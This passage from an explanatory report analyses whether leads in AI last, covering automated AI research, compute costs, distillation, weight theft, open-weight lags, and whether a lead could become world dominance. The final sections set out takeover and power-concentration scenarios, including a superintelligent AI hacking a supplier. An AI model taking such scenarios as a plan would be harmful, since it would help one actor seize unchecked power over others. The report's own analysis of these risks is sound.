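Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses AI to speed up its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to speed up by less, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. These are OpenAI's own measurements, without an outside assessment like METR's.

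Public models show the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to The Next Web, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. This was around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering it. The new method sped up the whole field, and it did not stay with one lab for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a competitor four months later.

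METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that earlier acceleration. Anthropic's doubling comes on top of it.

### Faster is not the same as further ahead

If capability doubles every six months, a follower three months behind is half a doubling behind, so the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same three months is three doublings, and the leader is 8 times as capable. In this example, faster progress turns a small gap in capability into a large one, even though the follower is still three months behind.

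But the time lead might not stay at three months. If the leader switches from doubling every six months to doubling every month, the lead will then depend on when the follower makes the same switch.

| When the follower speeds up | Leader's advantage after 3 months | Leader's advantage after 12 months | Time lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 2 weeks |
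| Three months later | 8 times | 8 times | 3 months |
| Never | 8 times | About 1,400 times | More than 5 years |

If everyone gets the new research tools at once, the capability gap stays the same and the time lead shrinks to two weeks. If each lab speeds up only when its own models reach a certain level, the follower speeds up three months after the leader, and the capability gap grows to eightfold and then stops growing. The gap keeps growing only if the leader has a lasting advantage in speed.

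Monthly doubling is an extreme case. At 1.9 times the old pace, the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic, the leader's capability would double about every 3.2 months in this example. After a year, the leader would be about five times as capable as a follower that hadn't sped up at all, and 14 months ahead of it. That would be a serious lead, but a follower that sped up in time could prevent most of it.

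METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so the result doesn't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The reports from OpenAI suggest that at least two labs are speeding up at around the same time.

A leader's speed also depends on how many chips it has. Automated researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments, so a follower with slightly worse software but twice as many chips might progress faster. A leader could therefore lose its software advantage if a follower with more chips automated its research soon after the leader did.

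### Where RAND's upper bound comes from

The row in which the follower never speeds up resembles the case Sytsma used to decide how strongly AI could widen a lead by itself. In the RAND model, λx is the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself, and its highest value is 0.5. Sytsma obtained that value by multiplying four numbers:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the extra software progress that the follower fails to copy | 0.25 | Assumption |
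| Share of software progress that counts towards technology in the model | 0.5 | Assumption, consistent with estimates that algorithms supply 40 to 60 percent of AI progress |
| Extra speed from automated research | 3 | Research four times as fast, chosen from a range of three to six, minus the original speed |
| Normal growth in software per year, in logarithms | 1.4 | An estimated doubling time of six months |

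Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives 0.525, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. Only the last factor, 1.4, comes from a measured trend. The fourfold speed-up comes from scenarios by Eth and Davidson in which AI has fully automated AI research. No lab had done this by late 2026.

The 0.25, the share of the extra progress that followers fail to copy, matters most for whether leads last, and it is a guess about the point in dispute. If followers copied all but a tenth of the extra progress, the upper bound would be 0.21. λx would then be positive in about 41 percent of the simulations instead of 62.5 percent, and fewer leads would grow by themselves. If followers copied only half of it, the bound would be about 1.05.

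The calculation also doesn't match the equation that uses it. The calculation gives the amount by which the gap grows each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λx of 0.5, the gap widens at about a tenth of the calculated rate when the leader is only 10 percent ahead, and at more than four times the calculated rate when the leader's technology is 100 times as good. The model may therefore understate how quickly automated research would widen a small lead and overstate how quickly it would widen a huge one.

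### The follower's shortcut

The economist Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improving AI would secure a lead. Suppose the leader builds model A, uses it to build B, and uses B to build C, paying for research and training at every step. If it then sells access to C, a follower can use C to build the next model, D, without having built A or B. The follower may catch up with the leader or overtake it after spending far less.

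The saving could be large, since failed experiments are a big part of the cost of each new model. The shortcut also gets better as the leader's models improve, because a model that can do more of the research leaves less for the follower to work out. Under these conditions, the leader's product weakens the feedback loop that would otherwise widen its lead.

The leader can respond by forbidding customers to use its models to build competing ones, but it's not clear how a company would enforce this, legally or technically, when AI research looks much like other programming. A stronger response is to keep the best model for internal use and sell a weaker or more specialised one. This protects a lead better when progress is fast. If the leader always waits three months before releasing a model, the follower's research tools are three months out of date. The leader's tools are then about 1.4 times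 as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The leader can also limit how much outsiders use the model. Automated research may need thousands of copies running for weeks, so a limit could hold back a rival lab without affecting most customers. A lab faces no such limit on its own model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use 10,000 times as much compute to run their AI as outside users do.

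Keeping a model internal is expensive, though, because the lab forgoes revenue it needs to pay for more chips. Customers may also leave if a rival releases something nearly as good. Waiting makes sense for a leader only if its lead is large, its investors are patient or the research gains are worth more than the lost sales. The faster AI improves itself, the more likely the research gains are to outweigh those sales.

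Anthropic's redactions are weak evidence that labs already see the danger. The company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI similarly hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models to stop competitors from training on it.

Secrecy fails if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters). The thief would get the result of all the leader's earlier steps and could use the model without restrictions. The more a leader relies on keeping its best model internal, the more its lead depends on security.

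A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and test its ideas. China has only a small share of the world's AI compute, so a Chinese lab with the leader's best model probably could not match the leader's research for long on software alone. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If further progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it required many more chip factories, industrial capacity would matter most, and China and the Gulf states could have a much larger role.

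## How rivals catch up

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls every year, so a follower can often reach the leader's present level later on a smaller budget. The cost of training a program to correctly classify 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls in cost to cheaper chips and better algorithms. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for the ImageNet test every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, which would bring $1,000 down to about $6 in four years, close to what happened.

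### What a compute lead buys

Cheaper compute helps everyone. More developers can afford any given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run and the follower spends $10 million, with costs falling at the rate above. The follower can afford to train today's best model in about 22 months. By then, the leader's $100 million buys what $1 billion would buy now. If neither changes its budget, the follower stays 22 months behind.

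Cheaper compute therefore spreads each capability without displacing the leader. The biggest spenders reach a new capability first and have it to themselves until the cost falls far enough for others to afford it. Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others and kept new algorithms secret, which makes followers wait longer. The lead shrinks when improving a model past some point stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now brings almost no benefit.

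Followers in AI have caught up faster than this model implies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. An elevenfold saving should take nearly two years at Pilz and colleagues' rates, or about 17 months even if software efficiency doubles every six months, as Sytsma assumes. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that greater compute efficiency isn't the whole explanation. Followers may also be copying leaders or tuning their models to the tests.

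More compute does not guarantee first place. xAI may have used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 never topped the index.

### The argument that gaps close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even a developer with a small, fixed budget will end up close to the leader, because compute has diminishing returns. Each further improvement in a language model takes a much larger increase in compute, so the leader's extra money eventually buys very little.

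They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A published scaling law relates it to training compute C:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Both developers start with $1,000. Better chips and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by about 3.9 a year. The leader also spends about 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The equation then gives the following losses above the floor:

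| Years | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 52 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. Under an older scaling law with weaker returns to compute, it peaks after nine or ten years. The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast, because the leader's budget would by then exceed $100 trillion, about what the world produces in a year.

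In this argument, the capability gap between the small developer and the leader, as measured by loss, narrows even though the small developer falls further behind in time. After ten years, the small developer reaches the loss that the leader reached after 5.2 years, so it is almost five years behind. After twenty years, it is almost ten years behind.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models and found mixed evidence. Among models that cost users about the same to run, scores on a common knowledge test had moved close to the best available. Among models of a fixed size, however, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They are also unsure whether the argument covers models that learn from their own attempts at problems, because these may not have the fixed limit that a model approaches when it imitates human text.

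### Which gaps close

All three of these researchers also worked on the July 2026 paper by Fogelson and colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Its result, described earlier, limits the claim to measures that have an upper limit or that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The second condition assumes reasonably regular growth.)

After t years, the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of 14^t and the small developer's by 3.9^t. The logarithms of these factors are straight lines with different slopes, so the gap between them keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again gives two curves that settle a fixed distance apart, about 0.66 with these growth rates. The double logarithm is therefore the dividing line. A measure that grows like it has a permanent gap of constant size. The follower catches up only on measures that grow more slowly, and very few useful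 measures do.

Error rates show how much the choice matters. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose the leader always has 90 times as much compute as the follower, and both increase their compute about three-million-fold over the years.

| | Follower | Leader | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at first | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2 |
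| Error rate later | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 2 |
| Steps completed without error half the time, at first | 7 | 14 | 7 steps | 2 |
| Steps completed without error half the time, later | 69 | 138 | 69 steps | 2 |

The gap in accuracy has shrunk to a tenth of its original size. The leader still makes half as many mistakes, and its advantage on long jobs has grown tenfold when counted in steps. These are the same two models throughout. (The last two rows assume that one wrong step ruins the job and that errors are independent, which is harsher than most real work.)

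As with the two software engineers described earlier, people who check a model's work care more about its accuracy, while people who hand over whole projects care more about how long a job it can finish. Accuracy is also the better measure when a capability matters mainly because someone has it at all. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably reproduce a software vulnerability. Once a follower's model can do that too, the follower has the ability even if the leader's model is more skilled.

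A stronger system keeps its advantage in direct contests. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program no longer has an advantage against people, but it still wins when it plays a weaker program. Pilz and colleagues expect the same in trading and lawsuits, where a slight edge over an opponent can bring most of the reward.

A gap that must eventually close can still grow first, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it may take a long time to close. They also assume that everyone benefits from better algorithms. If leaders keep their algorithms secret, followers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

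### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI's index has no upper limit, and Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that capability on this kind of scale rises with the logarithm of compute. A follower on a fixed budget should therefore keep falling further behind on the index. Real followers haven't, which suggests they have been raising their budgets, copying the leader, or both.

Since Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, several other researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models in different ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of the Epoch index built from cybersecurity tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a cybersecurity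 comparison by the British government's AI institute.

| Measurement | Date | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| British institute, cybersecurity, reported by Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
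| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. If the figure is based on that model, an open-weight model now matches the most capable public model of six months ago.

Most of these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

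A lag in months also doesn't measure whether the follower's model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of models on one set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was designed. They think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, can do much of the programming that customers pay Anthropic for. Open models could therefore have become a much greater threat to the leaders' income even though their lag in months has barely changed.

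When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could complete. If that still holds, open models that are eight points behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

### The United States and China

Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

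Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a more recent case near the low end. In Epoch AI's September data, it scores above the American record of 5 February and below the record of 5 March. At release it was between 4 and 5.5 months behind, depending on which date one counts from, and about five points below the leader.

The range can be much wider than that, because the frontier moves in jumps. DeepSeek's R1 beat a record OpenAI had set four months earlier, but not the one from five weeks earlier. Either number fairly describes R1's lag. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

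Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, with Stanford University's annual AI Index putting the best US and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in April. That is a difference in scores, and a lag of several months can easily produce it when scores are rising slowly or nearing a limit.

### Publication and open weights

Followers once learned most of what they needed from published research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues wrote that new algorithms now spread only through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change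 employers.

A technique is easier to rediscover independently once someone has shown that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model without explaining how to build one, but rivals learned from it that the approach worked and was worth their compute. DeepSeek soon built its own version and published the method. A follower can therefore publish what the leader kept secret, which helps other followers catch up even faster.

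Open weights save a follower more than a paper does, because the follower can start from a finished model and pay only for any training it adds. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use. A developer that releases weights can't take the model back, charge for it later or stop people from removing its safeguards.

Downloading open-weight models helps followers catch up with one another more than with the leader, since those models are themselves months behind. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba has done so for many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists one of its best, Qwen3.7-Max from May 2026, as available only through Alibaba's servers. A developer close to the frontier has more to lose by opening its models, so followers may have fewer open models to build on as they approach the frontier.

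### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer only needs enough access to ask the stronger model questions, not its weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a rival whose terms forbid it.

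Imitating a leader's model can be very cheap, but the imitation may be less capable than it seems. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a small model built on Meta's LLaMA and trained with 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested their own imitations of ChatGPT. Human raters thought the copies nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the copies had mainly learned its style and closed little of the gap on tasks that the examples didn't cover.

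Later results were more impressive because the stronger models wrote out their reasoning, which gives the student model a method to copy as well as an answer. For its paper on R1, DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by having it practise on problems, and distilled another of the same size by training it on R1's answers. The first scored 47 percent on a hard mathematics competition, and the distilled model scored 72.6 percent. Distillation needed only about 800,000 examples.

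In that case, DeepSeek was copying its own model. The evidence that rivals copy each other's models comes largely from the companies that say they were copied. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax.

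If Anthropic's count is right, the labs took 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek's experiment used, which is easily enough to affect their models. But we can't tell from the count how much of their progress came from distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot also do original research, and a distilled model needs a good base model. A follower that relied on distillation alone would also struggle to overtake the leader, because it would be learning to reproduce answers the leader could already give.

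Leaders defend themselves mainly by making it difficult to collect their models' outputs on a large scale. They check who their customers are, limit how many requests each account can make, look for patterns of questions that resemble data collection, and share information about suspicious accounts. Some hide most of a model's reasoning and show users a summary. None of these measures is fully reliable, because a single request from a copier may look just like one from a customer, and a copier can spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

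Defences can also annoy paying customers. According to Louie in *TAI #209*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that could make it perform worse on some machine-learning work. Two days later Anthropic apologised and withdrew the safeguard. Programmers who build AI are among the best customers for these models, so a leader can't easily cut off potential rivals without harming its own sales.

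### Theft

Of these routes, only stealing the weights can bring a follower level with the leader immediately. The stolen model even has the abilities that would be hard to distil.

The known leaks of model weights involved people who already had legitimate access, and none of the leaked models was the best in the world. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model.

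The clearest criminal case involved stolen designs rather than model weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the systems that run them while secretly working with Chinese companies. Thefts by governments are less likely to end in court, so public cases may be a poor guide to how much theft occurs.

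In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They recommended keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and planning for insiders who turn against the company. Because the weights of a frontier model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, a developer can also gain time to notice a theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this.

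Strong security slows research, because researchers work faster when they can use the weights freely. If a leader four months ahead slowed its work by a third to guard the weights, and its rivals maintained their pace, it would lose much of its lead within a year. The slowdown may still be justified, because a single successful theft could eliminate the whole lead.

### Who has led since 2022

Epoch AI's index doesn't cover models from before 2023, but MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, gives an idea of who was ahead in 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent in March. Google's PaLM scored 69.3 percent in April, and an improved version reached 75.2 percent in October. The public couldn't use any of them. Most people first encountered the technology that November in ChatGPT, which ran on a model that scored lower on this test.

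OpenAI took the lead with GPT-4 in March 2023. The dates below come from the version of the index that Epoch AI used in September 2026, with consecutive records by the same company combined.

| Company | Took the lead | Days in front | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
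| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 | Claude Fable 5 |

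By 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models ranked second in November.

According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4 has led for even a third as long as GPT-4 did, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models, since eight of the 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4 replaced one from the same company. OpenAI led for about 80 percent of the time between March 2023 and September 2026. Rivals overtook it four times before June 2026, and it regained the lead within twelve weeks each time.

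Leads based on a single model have been short, but OpenAI's ability to produce the next leading model lasted for more than three years, and the American lead over China has never been interrupted. Rivals copied OpenAI's models faster than they copied whatever brought it back to the lead each time, whether that was money, compute, staff or experience.

Some of these changes of leader may not have happened. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the later version puts Claude Fable 5 ahead by less than a point. Counting only clear differences would make several of the leads longer. Leads have been hard to keep so far, but the record covers less than four years and a handful of companies, which is too little to show that they must be.

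### When the best model stays inside

The index counts a model from its release, not from when its developer had it working. Those dates can be far apart, as they were for Google in 2022 and again for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in the spring but held it back from general release as too dangerous. Fable 5 followed about two months later, and AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* describes it as the same model with guardrails. If so, Anthropic may already have had the best model while the index still showed OpenAI in front.

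Even a released model can become unavailable. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone, as Louie recounts. The public then couldn't use the most capable model on the index.

Delayed releases distort every lag in this section. If the leader waits two months before releasing a model and the follower releases at once, a measured lag of four months is really six. The index could also record a false change of leader. A company that is four months ahead but waits six months to release would appear to fall behind, even though its internal models were still ahead of its rivals'.

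Secrecy would also change how quickly followers catch up, though we can't estimate from past lags by how much. Rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to. They also wouldn't see which new approaches work, so they would waste more compute on ones that don't. Theft and departing staff would matter more, because they would be the main ways left to learn from the leader.

Cheaper chips would still help followers, but far more slowly. At the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, a given model becomes ten times cheaper to train in about 20 months with both better chips and shared algorithms, but takes nearly seven years to do so with better chips alone. Followers would find some of the missing algorithms themselves, so the true figure lies between the two. It depends on how much of the leaders' recent progress their rivals could have worked out without seeing it.

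## From a lead in AI to lasting dominance

A country or company could lead in AI for years and become very rich without being able to control anyone else. A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it in 2014, is a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for an actor to dominate the whole world. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with this advantage might still not dominate the world, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail.

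A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could overcome all its rivals even if they joined forces. Lesser advantages leave rivals able to resist. A lead means only that rivals' models are worse for now. Market power lets a company charge more than it could under competition, but a court can still break the company up. A decisive economic advantage makes rival countries steadily poorer by comparison, but they keep their own governments and armies.

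The argument that a lead in AI could end in lasting dominance has four premises:

1. The lead lasts or grows.
2. The leader can turn it into economic or military power.
3. Nobody stops the leader in time.
4. The leader can hold on to its position.

If each of the four premises had a 60 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 13 percent.

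### Short leads in fast times

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one AI project could take over the world through gradual progress, without the sudden jump in abilities that people who expected such a takeover often imagined. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead was probably enough to dominate, since the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a secretive company might keep one for several years.

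Kokotajlo later decided that this last step was wrong because a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up, as in his example of the two cars. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

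He still thinks a lead of that length would be enough if someone had it. America's average lead of seven months over China falls within his range. But a seven-month lead would match a 30-year lead in the industrial era only if progress were about 50 times as fast as it was then and the lead survived the acceleration. The lead is more likely to survive if the leader speeds up mainly through its own automated research, which followers can't use.

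Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of the 2019 argument. He argued that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on developing more, so a company that hoards its technology should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a government could support a secretive project for a few years. Christiano's point looks strong for today's companies. Anthropic has compute commitments worth about thirteen years of its revenue, so it can hardly stop selling, though it could sell weaker models and keep the best for itself.

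### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without conquest, through economic growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could grow to make up almost the whole world economy. He calls his conclusions speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Davidson expects growth to behave differently once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger. In his formula, where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the pace, output after t years is:

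Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. If k is 0.001, the leader grows at 6 percent a year at first and the others at 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
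| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a period before physical limits take effect.

The other countries count as a single economy here because they can trade with one another. If the leader started with 40 units and the others had 60, the others would outgrow the leader. So the leader must start with more than half of world output, and no country now has more than a quarter, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (With a 25 percent share, the ratio of American output to everyone else's is one to three, and multiplying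 that by eight gives eight to three, or 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Many economists doubt that growth will be nearly this fast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent for advanced economies as a more reasonable baseline. If the United States grew at 5 percent a year and everyone else at 2 percent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 percent to only 34 percent in 15 years, and would take about 38 years to reach half.

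The Industrial Revolution is also weaker evidence for a huge jump in growth than it first appears. British income per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02 percent from 1850, roughly 15 times as fast. But Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, points out that growth used to vary so much that single years at ten times the average were fairly common, whereas they are much rarer now. A jump of the same size relative to normal year-to-year variation would today take growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 percent. This undermines the precedent, but not Davidson's main reason for expecting faster growth, which is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could replace all human labour.

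Another difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to reinvent the machines it now buys from ASML. Davidson replies that even if a complete break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would stay the same. An economy that doubles every year or faster soon makes up such a loss. The leader could also use the threat of a break to get better terms of trade.

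### How fast could others copy?

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. American companies would earn the most by using their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try this, by extending today's chip controls.

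Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that if the leader's economy moved 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take a new product apart and make their own version, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since a copier starts with clues.

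The two came closer to agreeing when they considered how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson estimated that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a follower might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, so that followers would get AI nearly as good as the leader's, perhaps while the leader still had years of factory building ahead.

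Much of their remaining disagreement is about how fast robots and factories could multiply. If physical capital doubles once a year, a six-month head start gives the leader about 1.4 times as much capital as a follower. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. Kokotajlo thought it entirely possible, though less likely than not, that superintelligent AI could develop microscopic self-building machines within three months. Both are guessing, because nobody has run an economy of this kind.

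Suppliers could also slow the leader down. Davidson suggested that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligent AI could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, or outbidding it for its suppliers.

Even if ideas spread, some countries may be unable to use them. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, expects poor countries to find exporting harder and to lose investment to rich ones, when growth depends on owning robots. Copying might therefore let other rich countries keep competing while poor ones fall further behind.

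A leader might gain military power before it dominated the world economy. Kokotajlo estimates that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed is worth 50 years of military technology. But advanced weapons need fuel, parts and materials. One reply to his 2019 argument was that if the Germany of 1939 had been transported to 1910, its forces would soon have collapsed without the trade that supplied them. Complete domination would also require a way to counter other countries' nuclear weapons.

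### Who could stop the leader?

Governments might have very little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50 percent and said that political institutions had no serious strategy for one.

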